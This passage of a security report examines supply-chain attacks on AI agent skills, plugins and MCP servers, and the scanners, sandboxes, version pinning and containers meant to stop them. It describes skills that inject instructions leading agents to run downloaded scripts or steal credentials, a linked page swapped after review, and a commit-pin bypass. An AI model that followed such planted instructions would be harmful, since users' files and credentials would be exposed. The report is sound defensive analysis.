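| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 (15.5%) |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | – | 2,542 (63.6%) |
| Cisco, static | Rules | 35.6% | – | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 (2.1%) |
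| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 (0.1%) |

VirusTotal appears to perform very well on the real skills but poorly on the full set. It detected 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. It may have had an advantage with the real skills because many had already appeared in public reports.

VirusTotal's four false alarms probably also understate how often it flags harmless skills. Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from the most downloaded ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. In ClawHub's own data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawScan rated clean.

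Most scanners did worse when the attack consisted of text. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of malicious code but 74.8% of prompt injections, while Cisco's static rules detected 46.9% and 18.7%. Sentry's full mode, the strongest scanner, detected 97.6% of prompt injections according to the study's detailed results, although the abstract suggests that its detection rate also dropped sharply on those attacks. However, Sentry also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills.

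Older tools built to scan software packages or filter prompt injection either missed most malicious skills or flagged nearly everything. When a flag from either of two tools counted, some pairs detected 100% of malicious skills, but one of those pairs also flagged every harmless skill.

Most of the better scanners send the skill to a commercial model, but a company may not want to share its private code that way. Ou and colleagues built SkillLite to work with small models that run locally. Ordinary code collects suspicious passages, and the model then judges them against the skill's stated purpose. On MalSkillBench, SkillLite took about 27 seconds per skill and reached an F1 score of 0.905. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and a perfect score is 1. SkillLite scored 0.807 on a separate set with malicious skills confirmed in real marketplaces.

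### Comparing declared and actual behaviour

A skill's metadata tells users what it is for, and its code and instructions determine what it does. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compare the two using a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials or contacting a network. The three work at Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. If $D$ is the set of capabilities that a skill declares and $A$ the set that it actually has, the mismatches are

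$$U = A \setminus D \qquad \text{and} \qquad O = D \setminus A$$

$U$ contains undisclosed capabilities and $O$ contains declared ones that the skill never uses. If a weather skill declares only network access but also reads saved passwords, the password access belongs to $U$.

Ordinary programs extract capabilities from the code and structured metadata, while a language model reads the descriptions and instructions and must quote the passage that supports each capability. The method also follows chains of actions, because reading a file, encoding it and sending data are each common in legitimate skills but together may amount to theft.

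A mismatch between a skill's description and its code is poor evidence of malice. Of 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry, 80.0% had at least one mismatch, so blocking every such skill would remove most of the registry. A classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight, such as incomplete documentation or settings copied from a template. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compared descriptions with code, as part of a broader audit. More than 90% of the popular ClawHub skills it examined failed that audit. SkillProbe also looks for pairs of skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together, for example when one skill's output can trigger a risky action in another. Scanning skills one at a time can't detect these pairs.

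To detect malware, Wu and colleagues gave a language model each skill along with the comparison. If the model labels a skill safe despite strong evidence of malware, such as code that downloads and runs a program, a fixed rule overrides it. On 906 test skills, this method detected 92.8% of the 404 malicious ones and flagged 11 of the 502 harmless ones (2.2%). But the team had generated 360 of the malicious skills with published attack methods. The method detected 28 of the 44 real ones (64%), and with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 76%. Without the comparison, the same model detected only 14 of the 44.

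The method records that data leaves the computer but not where it goes, so it treats sending a password to the correct service the same as sending it to a thief. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* adds that an attacker who had studied the method could write descriptions that mislead the model.

### Running the skill in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a scanner can run a skill and watch what happens. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SkillDetonate, in which an agent inside a container uses the skill as a customer's agent would. If the agent opens a sensitive file, such as a login key, the sandbox supplies a unique marker instead of the real contents. The sandbox then tracks the marker across files and programs, even if a program encodes it, and through the agent's own text.

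The sandbox raises an alarm if marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. If a skill creates new instructions while running, the agent carries those out too. The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, the share of harmless samples flagged rose from 2% to 16%, because many legitimate skills both open a sensitive file and use the network.

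SkillDetonate detected 97% of synthetic attacks and wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless samples (2%). With so few samples, the true false-alarm rate could be from under 1% to almost 6%. In the same study, most static scanners missed disguised malicious skills.

SkillDetonate detected 87% of the real malicious skills it was tested on. The test covered 622 of the 703 wild skills in MalSkillBench, those whose attacks the team could reproduce on a single Linux machine. If SkillDetonate had missed all of the other 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%. Most of the wild skills use fake prerequisites, so the 87% mainly reflects performance on that type of attack.

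On the same 622 skills in their original form, Cisco's scanner scored 98.6% and the sandbox scored 87.6%. Ji and colleagues label Cisco's scanner static, but they report that it used 5,600 tokens per skill, so it was probably running with a language model. That would explain why its result is so close to the 98.2% for that mode in MalSkillBench.

Most of the sandbox's misses occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. That protects users whose agents behave the same way, but another model might follow the instruction. Other attacks did nothing because they needed a server that no longer existed or an account that the testers hadn't set up, and a few ran out of time.

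Each test takes about 153 seconds, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. At 500 submissions a day, ClawHub's rate in early February, one machine would need about 21 hours to test a day's skills. Testing all 67,453 skills from the May snapshot would take one machine 119 days, or a hundred machines a little over a day. Testing new skills is therefore manageable, but frequently retesting every skill would take a lot of computing time.

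### A page that changed after the review

All of these checks examine a skill at one moment, and AIR's test in June 2026 exploited the period after the check. The skill, brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. Its instructions were for the agent to install a component by following documentation at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR.

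During the review, the web address led to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR got the skill accepted into a repository with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. AIR later substituted a page that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's e-mail address to AIR, but a criminal could have used the same access to take files.

The scanners had approved the skill's files, and those files never changed. ClawHub's daily scans would have had the same problem, because they re-examine the stored package. A sandbox that followed the link during the review would have found genuine documentation. Pinning the skill to one version wouldn't have helped either, since the linked page wasn't part of the skill.

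Readers can check parts of AIR's account against public sources. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), a public audit record dated 23 April, rates the skill safe and describes AIR's address as the vendor's own. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) lists 27,500 installs and 37,600 stars for the repository. According to The Hacker News, the security company Trail of Bits had already bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by skills.sh, which independently supports AIR's point about the scanners' limits.

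AIR's figure of 26,000 agents is harder to verify because it counts messages the script sent back, which only AIR has. The similar number of installs doesn't confirm it, since installs and agents aren't the same thing. Nobody outside AIR has confirmed that the skill reached corporate accounts or that AIR could have taken full control of every agent.

A scanner can flag an installation source that someone else can change, even though it can't predict what the page will contain next month. ClawHub did this when it reviewed a similar Stitch skill and asked for an explicit, trusted source for the component. A marketplace could require skills to include what they need or specify a fixed release, but that would inconvenience many honest authors who link to documentation because it stays up to date.

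### Why most flagged skills may be harmless

A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many skills are malicious in the first place. If $p$ is the share of malicious skills, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged skills that are malicious is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table applies SkillDetonate's synthetic results, 97% and 2%, to 100,000 skills. It uses the 0.16% malware rate from two marketplaces in January and the 11.9% that Koi found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc.

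| | 0.16% malicious | 11.9% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 11,900 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 155 | 11,543 |
| Harmless skills | 99,840 | 88,100 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,997 | 1,762 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 7% | 87% |

Automatic blocking would remove about 13 harmless skills for every malicious one at the lower rate, but more than six malicious skills for every harmless one at the higher rate. A marketplace could reasonably block flagged skills automatically during an attack like ClawHavoc and hold them for review at other times.

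In quiet periods, when 0.16% of skills are malicious, the detection rate has little effect on the share of flagged skills that are malicious. Using the 87% detection rate measured on real skills lowers that share only from 7.2% to 6.5%. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall from 2% to about 0.16% for half of the flagged skills to be malicious. To show that a scanner is that accurate, its makers would need to test about 1,900 harmless skills with no false alarms, whereas SkillDetonate's test used 150.

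The same calculation makes the MalSkillBench scores less impressive. About 80% of the skills that Sentry's full mode flagged were malicious, but so were half of all the skills in the benchmark. At a prevalence of 0.16%, 0.7% of the flagged skills, or one in 150, would be malicious. For VirusTotal, the share would be 26%, but it would miss nearly four-fifths of the malicious skills. A match with a known malicious file is therefore a better reason to block a skill automatically than a flag from a language model.

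People can review the remaining flags if there aren't too many. On a marketplace as large as ClawHub was in May, a scanner with SkillDetonate's error rates would flag about 1,450 skills at the lower prevalence. Assuming 15 minutes per review, one person could check them in nine working weeks, and the flags from 500 new skills a day would add less than three hours of work a day. Reviewing the 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious would take that person about three years. ClawHub shows users a warning on these skills instead, and people who see a warning on more than a third of all skills will probably learn to ignore it.

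Requiring a second scanner to agree could shorten the queue. If its errors were independent of the first one's and its rates were also 97% and 2%, then 79% of the skills flagged by both would be malicious. In practice, a harmless skill that handles passwords is likely to trigger both, and one scanner may miss an attack that the other recognizes. Of the 206 skills rated malicious in ClawHub's results, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, so requiring both to agree would have caught at most 14.

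Malware isn't spread evenly, so reviewers can also consider who published a skill and what kind of skill it is. A flag on one of fifty nearly identical cryptocurrency skills from a new account deserves more suspicion than the same flag on an established developer's backup tool. Checking the new account's skills first would have caught most of ClawHavoc quickly, but it would do little against a hijacked account with a good record.

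Users can rely more on a clean result from such a scanner than on a flag. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, only about 0.02% of those that pass would be malicious, even at the lower detection rate of 87%. But a clean result covers only what the skill contained or fetched during the scan. AIR's skill would have counted as harmless on the day of its review, and its users' safety depended on what AIR later put on the page.

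## Fixing versions and controlling updates

A clean scan is of little use if the agent runs different files a week later. *Pinning* means fixing an installed component to one exact version or commit, so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. Pinning doesn't remove malicious code or flaws already in that version, but it gives people time to examine a new release, or to hear from others that it is malicious, before it runs on their machines.

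| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Which release of one package to install | The packages underneath it |
| Commit | The exact files of one repository | Dependencies, linked web pages and installers that don't check |
| Lock file with hashes | The exact files of every direct and transitive package | Installers that ignore it, and anything already bad when someone wrote it |
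| Signature or publishing record | Which key or pipeline produced a file | Whether the source code was honest |
| Internal mirror | Which releases a company's machines can install | Downloads from elsewhere, and bad releases it has already accepted |
| Agent bill of materials | Which components an agent has | Everything else, since it only records them |

On npm and PyPI, publishers can't overwrite a file they have released, so a version number fairly reliably identifies one package. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends specifying the version in an MCP server's settings. If the settings name version 1.2.3, the agent won't pick up 1.2.4 until somebody changes them. But the owner of a git repository can move a version tag to different code, as TeamPCP did with the Trivy scanner's tags in March. A commit hash is safer because git calculates it from the contents.

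A *lock file* lists the exact version, and usually the hash, of every direct and transitive package. An installer that uses the file checks each download against its listed hash and stops if they don't match.

### A pinned server that kept changing

Pinning an MCP server to an exact version can still leave its dependencies free to change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports measurements by James Lagermann, director of technical alliances at the network security company Corelight. He examined the MCP servers on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab, where the settings named an exact release or commit for each server. Over five weeks, with the settings unchanged, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies.

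Twenty-three of that server's 69 packages changed versions, including the encryption library and the MCP development kit. The servers on this workstation made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall. A hostile release of any of the 69 packages could have used the same access.

The assistants started their servers with uvx, a launcher that downloads and runs a Python package from a single line of settings. One community server's project included a lock file with hashes, but uvx didn't use it. The version pin applied only to the server package itself, so each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it read the package's declared dependencies and chose versions of roughly 60 packages from PyPI.

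One server started 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored environment, but the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. If a hostile version of a dependency is available for two and a half hours and the server's declared range allows it, a server rebuilt every 48 hours on average has about a 5% chance (2.5/48) of installing it. Among 100 such workstations, around five would install it. If the launcher resolved dependency versions at every start instead, a server that starts nearly once an hour would almost certainly install it.

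Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could fetch new dependencies from a public registry. Some did so at every launch and others only at each new installation or image build, which exposes users much less. The 35 aren't a random sample, so the share among all MCP servers could be quite different. Lagermann says every administrator he has talked to used at least one server with this problem.

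The Lean community (2025), which develops a language for computer-checked proofs, had encountered the same behaviour in August 2025. In its chat archive, the developer of an MCP server reports that uvx had been updating the server's dependencies automatically, and that he had pinned the MCP package to one version. Users only had to restart the server to get the fix. Their settings didn't specify a version of the server, so uvx's automatic updating, which had caused the problem, also installed the fix.

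To stop the changes, Corelight froze five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, every list of installed packages matched the one from installation day. The 457 starts aren't independent tests, since there were only five installations and no remaining process that would change them, but they show that administrators can keep using frozen servers for normal work for at least two weeks.

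### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents install pinned plugins. A marketplace can pin a plugin by listing its repository address and a 40-character commit hash. After someone reviews the code at that commit, the agent should install exactly that code. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation for Copilot describes a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

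Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but didn't confirm that they had received it. Git can mistake a branch, which is a separate line of development, for a commit if the branch's name looks like a hash. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use this ambiguity to deliver different code while the agent reported that it had successfully installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a different ambiguity with the same result.

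*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which commit is actually on disk and stops if it doesn't match the pin.

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found as of 27 September |
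| Gemini CLI | Google has retired it for most users and won't fix it |

GitHub responded that its platform blocks branch names that imitate commit hashes. AIR replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Both statements are correct. GitHub's rule protects Copilot users whose plugins are on GitHub, but Bitbucket and many privately run git servers allow such names. Adding the missing check to Copilot would protect users wherever their plugins are hosted.

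Google refers Gemini CLI users to its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security says doesn't have this pinning system. Without pins, Antigravity isn't exposed to a pin bypass, but its users also lose the protection that pins are supposed to provide, unless it has another safeguard.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace approved a new version and moved its pin, the altered code could reach people who had installed the plugin months earlier. For agents without a fix, *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) recommends checking where each plugin is hosted and turning off automatic plugin updates where possible. A manual update would still fetch the wrong code, but the user would know that an update was taking place.

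AIR's *Plugin4Shell* says that millions of agents were affected and that customers of AIR's own marketplace and filter were safe. OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.146.0 includes a check of plugin commits, which supports the existence of the flaw, but its reach is harder to verify. The number of people at risk depends on how many plugins are hosted outside GitHub and how many of their repositories an attacker could control. Citing The Register, Sakis reported that no attacks were known as of 21 September.

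AIR also argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the agent fetches the code. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude other hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't help with Gemini CLI's variant.

### Signatures and trusted publishing

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key produced a file and that nobody has altered it since. Many open-source projects now use *trusted publishing* instead of managing keys. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the registry gives it a credential that expires within minutes, and npm also attaches a signed provenance record that names the repository and the commit.

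Trusted publishing removes the permanent token that an attacker could steal, as happened to LiteLLM in March, but it is optional. According to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026), npm revoked its old permanent tokens in December 2025, but developers could still create 90-day tokens that skip the second login step. Anyone who steals one can publish without access to the project's workflow.

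The other gap is that an attacker may be able to change the source code. On 9 September 2026, somebody used a maintainer's account to alter the release workflow of dforge-mcp, an MCP package on npm, and published a malicious version through it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the provenance record was valid and correctly identified the attacker's commit. CloudSEK, which analysed the attack, points out that provenance shows where a package was built but not whether its source code can be trusted.

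The same thing happened on a larger scale to keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. An attacker took over its GitHub account on 4 August, and the project's own workflow signed the malicious versions. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the worm reached more than 1,280 packages within hours.

Provenance records may be most useful as a warning when one is missing. If a package has carried a record for a year and a new release has none, somebody has probably published it by another route, as with the hijacked MemOS plugin that bypassed its project's build process. A company could refuse such releases automatically. CloudSEK suggests that maintainers also set an alert for changes to the conditions that start a release, to catch attackers who use the real workflow. At dforge-mcp, such an alert would have given maintainers 14 minutes'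 warning before the workflow could publish.

A lock file can preserve a bad release. If a developer updated the file while the malicious dforge-mcp version was current, the file would record that version and its hash, and every later installation from it would install the same version. CloudSEK treats a lock file that names this version as a warning sign in itself.

### npm's check of the repository name

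Trusted publishing on npm also had a flaw, which the security company Bloom Security reported in June 2026 and made public in October. GitHub's tokens contained the repository's permanent ID number, but npm compared only the repository's name. After a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish the package without stealing a credential.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined monthly downloads, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that npm ignored the number only until the first successful release from that repository. The exposed packages were therefore ones whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing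 but never used it from the listed repository.

GitHub, which owns npm, announced its fix on 2 October, 118 days after Bloom's report. An unused configuration now expires 48 hours after it is created, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. npm apparently still relies on the name during those 48 hours, but an attacker would have to claim it in that time.

In its statement to Help Net Security, GitHub doesn't mention older configurations that had already been used to publish a release. If The Hacker News describes the condition correctly, npm bound those at their first release, so they should be at little risk. Bloom says npm's integration with GitLab, a competing code host, has the same weakness. Bloom tried the attack only on its own package, and it is unknown whether anyone has used it against others.

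Maintainers can list their trusted publishers on npm and confirm that they still control each repository. Removing a repository's trusted publisher configuration before deleting the repository is also safer. Users have a harder task because Bloom hasn't published the package names. They can check which repository a provenance record names, but the attacker's repository would have the project's old name, so someone who doesn't know that the project has moved could easily accept it.

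### Internal mirrors

An internal mirror is a package registry that a company runs for its own machines, which install from it instead of the public registry. It offers only releases that a person or an automated check has approved. A mirror would have limited the changes Corelight saw, because uvx could have chosen only among approved versions.

A mirror doesn't help when the agent follows a skill's instructions to download a program from a website, or when a plugin comes straight from a git repository. The company also has to block direct connections to npm and PyPI, since one forgotten setting can make an installer download from them instead of the mirror. If the mirror has already accepted a malicious release, someone has to delete it from the mirror too.

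People can hardly approve every package by hand when agents install them. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. If each review took 15 minutes, reviewing 350 packages would take about 88 hours, more than half of one person's working month. Colleagues install many of the same packages, so a company wouldn't need to repeat every review for each developer. Still, most mirrors would have to approve ordinary releases automatically, after a scan and a waiting period, and reserve human review for packages that are unfamiliar or have access to important credentials.

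### Agent bills of materials

After an attack, a company first has to find out whether it has the affected component, which can be difficult. The engineer who discovered the March attack on LiteLLM had never asked for the package, which an MCP plugin had installed.

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's packages and their versions. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's inventory should also include models, prompts, tools, MCP servers, skills and stored memory. It should record how these are connected, for example which agent can send e-mail and whether a person has to approve each message. If a hostile skill can influence one agent, the connections show which tools the skill can reach.

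Wang and colleagues built a program that derives such an inventory from source code and compared it with three existing tools on 100 open-source agent projects.

| Tool | Projects completed | Components | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 98 | 2,295 | 1,008 |
| Drako | 100 | 971 | 107 |
| Trusera | 100 | 3,615 | 0 |
| Cisco | 100 | 141 | 22 |

Trusera's list is the longest, but it is mostly models and software packages and has no agents, prompts or tools. Drako found many of those, but none of its 107 connections linked an agent to its tools, prompts or model. The researchers designed the comparison around the connections their own program looks for, so that program's lead is unsurprising. But the other lists would do little to help someone find out what a compromised tool could affect.

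AgentFlow works on programs written with five common frameworks and excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. Users of those products need an inventory of installed add-ons instead, preferably taken from the running installation. The settings for Corelight's MCP server listed the same release for five weeks, so an inventory based on those settings would have missed all 15 sets of dependencies.

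### What a waiting period prevents

Several package managers can refuse releases younger than a chosen age. The hijacked releases with a known duration were all available for less than 12 hours, so a one-day delay would have kept them all off users' machines. The delay has to apply to transitive packages as well. Otherwise, a week-old MCP server can still bring in a dependency published ten minutes ago.

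Delaying updates helps only if somebody detects the attack in the meantime. The March attack on LiteLLM came to light because an engineer's computer crashed, which wouldn't have happened if everyone had delayed installing the update. But security companies scan new releases automatically and often identify a malicious package within minutes or hours. Widespread delays would prevent some accidental discoveries but wouldn't affect those scans.

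Delaying updates by a few days offers less protection with skills. The Paperclip copies were malicious for about three weeks before anyone removed them, so a user who waited even a week after the harmful change would still have received it. In AIR's experiment with the Stitch page, a delay would not have helped because there was no new release. Skills need a pinned copy, a check of every outside address they use and restrictions on what the agent can do.

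Waiting also postpones repairs. If a program's maintainers publish fixes at a rate of $\lambda$ per day and a user installs each one $D$ days late, the average number of published flaws still open on that user's machine is

$$N = \lambda D$$

OpenClaw had 470 advisories in the 75 days from 31 January to 15 April 2026, or about 6.3 a day. The table assumes that each fix appeared at the same time as its advisory.

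| Delay | Published OpenClaw flaws still open, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 |
| 3 days | 19 |
| 7 days | 44 |
| 30 days | 188 |

That was an exceptional period, and many of the flaws concerned chat apps that a given user hadn't connected. For a library that repairs one flaw a year, a seven-day delay leaves an average of 0.02 flaws open. A long delay therefore adds little risk for small, stable packages, but much more for an agent that is under heavy scrutiny and accepts messages from outside. Lengthening the delay from one day to seven would have left OpenClaw users with 38 more open flaws on average, without blocking any more of the hijacked releases whose duration is known.

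Freezing a component delays its updates indefinitely. When Corelight froze one community server, the lock file already listed older versions of 40 packages than uvx would have fetched that day, and some of these packages were important for security. The constant version changes under uvx had at least been delivering fixes.

### Exceptions for security fixes

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a short review period for new releases and a faster route for urgent, verified security fixes. Every night, Lagermann's team checks for known vulnerabilities in the MCP servers it maintains. If it finds one, it updates the server the next morning and records the change.

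An organization could make all new releases, including those of transitive packages, wait three days by default. A release could skip the wait if a source other than its own release notes, such as a public advisory, confirms that it fixes a flaw an attacker could reach in the organization's setup. The confirmation has to be independent because an attacker can also describe a hostile release as an urgent fix. The team would then update only the affected package while other new releases wait, check that its provenance points to the project's current repository, try it on one machine and write a new lock file.

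This rule depends on somebody announcing the flaw, which doesn't always happen. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention Plugin4Shell, and AIR didn't publish the flaw until three months later. The developers of OpenCode, another coding agent, fixed a critical flaw on 28 September 2026 without an advisory or an entry in the CVE catalogue. On Windows, the flaw could let a malicious MCP server run commands during login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* reports that Pillar Security, which found the flaw, disclosed it on 19 October and warned that ordinary vulnerability scanners wouldn't identify affected installations.

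With a three-day update delay, an OpenCode user would have received the fix on 1 October without knowing it was needed. A user who had pinned the version and updated only after an alert would have stayed exposed for at least another 18 days. People without a security team that checks for flaws nightly are therefore probably better off with a delay of a few days, which expires by itself, than with a permanent pin they may forget.

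## Limiting what a compromised component can reach

Some malicious add-ons will get past scanners, pins and waiting periods, as the Paperclip skills did for about three weeks. It therefore helps to work out beforehand an add-on's *blast radius*, meaning what it could read, change and contact once it runs. NanoClaw's *Security model* takes this approach, assuming that prompt injection will eventually succeed and that the agent will then act as if the attacker had written its instructions.

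### One skill in two installations

Suppose a skill turns receipts into an expense report, as advertised, but also has the agent run a helper program. That program searches for credentials, uploads them to the attacker's server and sets itself to run whenever the computer starts.

One user runs the agent directly on a laptop. Another runs it in a container that stores no keys and can access only the receipts folder. The container can connect only to the model provider and the user's mail service, through a gateway that adds the credentials.

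| What the skill might reach | Directly on the laptop | In the container |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts and the current conversation | Can read and change | Can read and change |
| Other documents | Can read and change | Not visible |
| Login keys, cloud credentials, browser sessions | Mostly readable | Not present |
| Key for the model provider | Can copy it | Can use it through the gateway |
| Mailbox | Can copy a stored login and use it later | Can use it while the agent runs |
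| Startup programs and the agent's settings | Can change | Out of reach |
| The attacker's server | Can contact | Blocked |
| Other machines on the local network | Can contact | Blocked |

In the container, the planned theft fails because the skill finds no credentials and can't reach the attacker's server. But it can still send the receipts and the conversation to the attacker from the user's own mail account. It can also leave a file in the receipts folder that the user later opens outside the container.

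Cleaning up is much easier for the second user, who has to check one folder, the agent's saved memory and the mailbox. The first user has to replace every credential on the laptop, end all active sessions and look for startup entries.

### Containers, virtual machines and folders

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel bug therefore affects every container on the host, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. The credential stealers in the marketplace cases mostly searched for files, so a correctly configured container would have kept most of those files from them.

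A virtual machine also protects less if it brings in too much from the host. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a sandbox for Claude Code on macOS that reuses the user's existing skills, plugins and agent login. This makes the first run easy, but a malicious skill already installed on the host would presumably enter the sandbox too and have access to the agent's login.

A simpler barrier is to run the agent under a separate user account on the same computer. If file permissions are strict, the agent can't read the main user's private files. Separate online accounts help too. If the agent has its own mailbox and the user forwards only the relevant messages to it, the agent can't expose the rest of the user's correspondence.

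NanoClaw and OpenClaw both offer containers, but with nearly opposite defaults.

| | NanoClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Container | One for every active session | Off until the user enables it |
| Visible files | Session folder, the agent group's workspace and read-only shared code | A separate workspace |
| Outbound network | Open until the user restricts it | None |
| Outside the container | Host process | Gateway and plugins |

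The file and network entries for OpenClaw apply once the user has enabled its sandbox with the standard Docker settings, which OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes. With NanoClaw's defaults, the expense skill would find no login keys but could upload the receipts anywhere. With OpenClaw's defaults, it could reach everything in the laptop column.

NanoClaw's containers run as an unprivileged user, and the host deletes each one after use. To give a container access to another folder, the user must add the folder to an allowlist that no container can reach. These folders are read-only unless the user allows writing, and NanoClaw always refuses folders with certain names, such as the one for login keys. OpenClaw lets the user choose no access, read-only access or full access to the agent's normal workspace.

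The effects of a malicious skill can outlast the disposable container it ran in. All sessions of a NanoClaw agent group share a workspace and memory, so an instruction the skill writes there can influence later sessions in new containers.

### Credentials added at request time

In NanoClaw, the agent's web requests go through a gateway on the host, which adds the credential that matches the destination and forwards the request. Some MCP servers won't start without a credential file, so NanoClaw gives them one containing a placeholder, which the gateway replaces in outgoing requests. A skill that searches the container finds only the placeholder. NanoClaw doesn't start the agent if the gateway is unavailable, and it no longer supports passing raw keys to containers.

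The agent can still use any account the user has granted it, and a skill could run up a large bill with a key it can't read. Passwords in a shared folder remain readable. The gateway becomes a valuable target because it holds all the keys and runs on the host.

OpenClaw's sandbox doesn't pass on the host's environment variables, which often contain keys. But if a skill needs a key, the user normally supplies it through the container's settings, where the skill can read and copy it.

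Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential is useful. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, compared with 45 days for a 90-day token. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one-hour tokens would probably have expired before the thieves began testing the stolen cloud credentials. But malware that is still running can use a token immediately or take its replacement. NanoClaw downloads one of its container images with a short-lived registry password created for that single download, and keeps the longer-lived account token that produces the password on the host.

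### Limits on outbound connections

NanoClaw configures programs in the container to use its gateway, but a program can ignore that setting and connect directly. An optional lockdown prevents this by placing the container on an internal network where the gateway is the only reachable address. The lockdown is off by default because it breaks tools that need a direct connection.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured this trade-off by planting attackers' instructions in a coding agent's project files. In a sandbox without a network connection, no attack did any harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger set. All 14 failed runs were upload tasks.

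They then let a program outside the sandbox deliver requests to an approved address. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to a request to that address. Restricting requests to an approved address is therefore weak protection if the attacker can read what arrives there, as on a public code-sharing site.

Checking the contents of requests helps somewhat. A check for known secrets allowed all the ordinary tasks but missed two attacks in the larger set. In a small test, a stricter rule about what the agent could publish blocked both attacks, but also blocked two harmless reports that differed only in formatting. After Singh and Srinivasa made the rule ignore such differences, it accepted both reports and still blocked both attacks. They used one model and tasks they had written themselves, so their results show possible failures but can't be used to estimate how often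 they occur.

### What stays outside the sandbox

OpenClaw's sandbox confines the agent's tools but not the Gateway or its plugins, so the hijacked MemOS plugin would have had the same access with the sandbox on. One sandbox mode protects against strangers in group chats but leaves out the agent's main session, so it doesn't protect against a malicious skill that the user calls there. Users can also allow "elevated" commands to run outside the sandbox.

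NanoClaw's host process runs outside its containers too, so a malicious package there would have the same access as the account running that process. The project waits three days before adopting new package versions and lets only four packages run install scripts. The coding agent that adds features to a user's copy has its own permissions and presumably also runs outside the containers. Docker promotes running NanoClaw inside Docker Sandboxes, a disposable environment that would presumably enclose the host process too.

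An isolation product can have the same gap, as when the worm in Tensorlake's development kit ran on developers' own computers.

Wrong settings can also undo isolation. OpenClaw once passed container settings to Docker without checking them. A malicious plugin or an altered settings file could give the container control of Docker, and through it the host. This flaw led to one of the 17 container advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues counted in February. OpenClaw now refuses to share system folders, Docker's control channel and common credential folders with containers.

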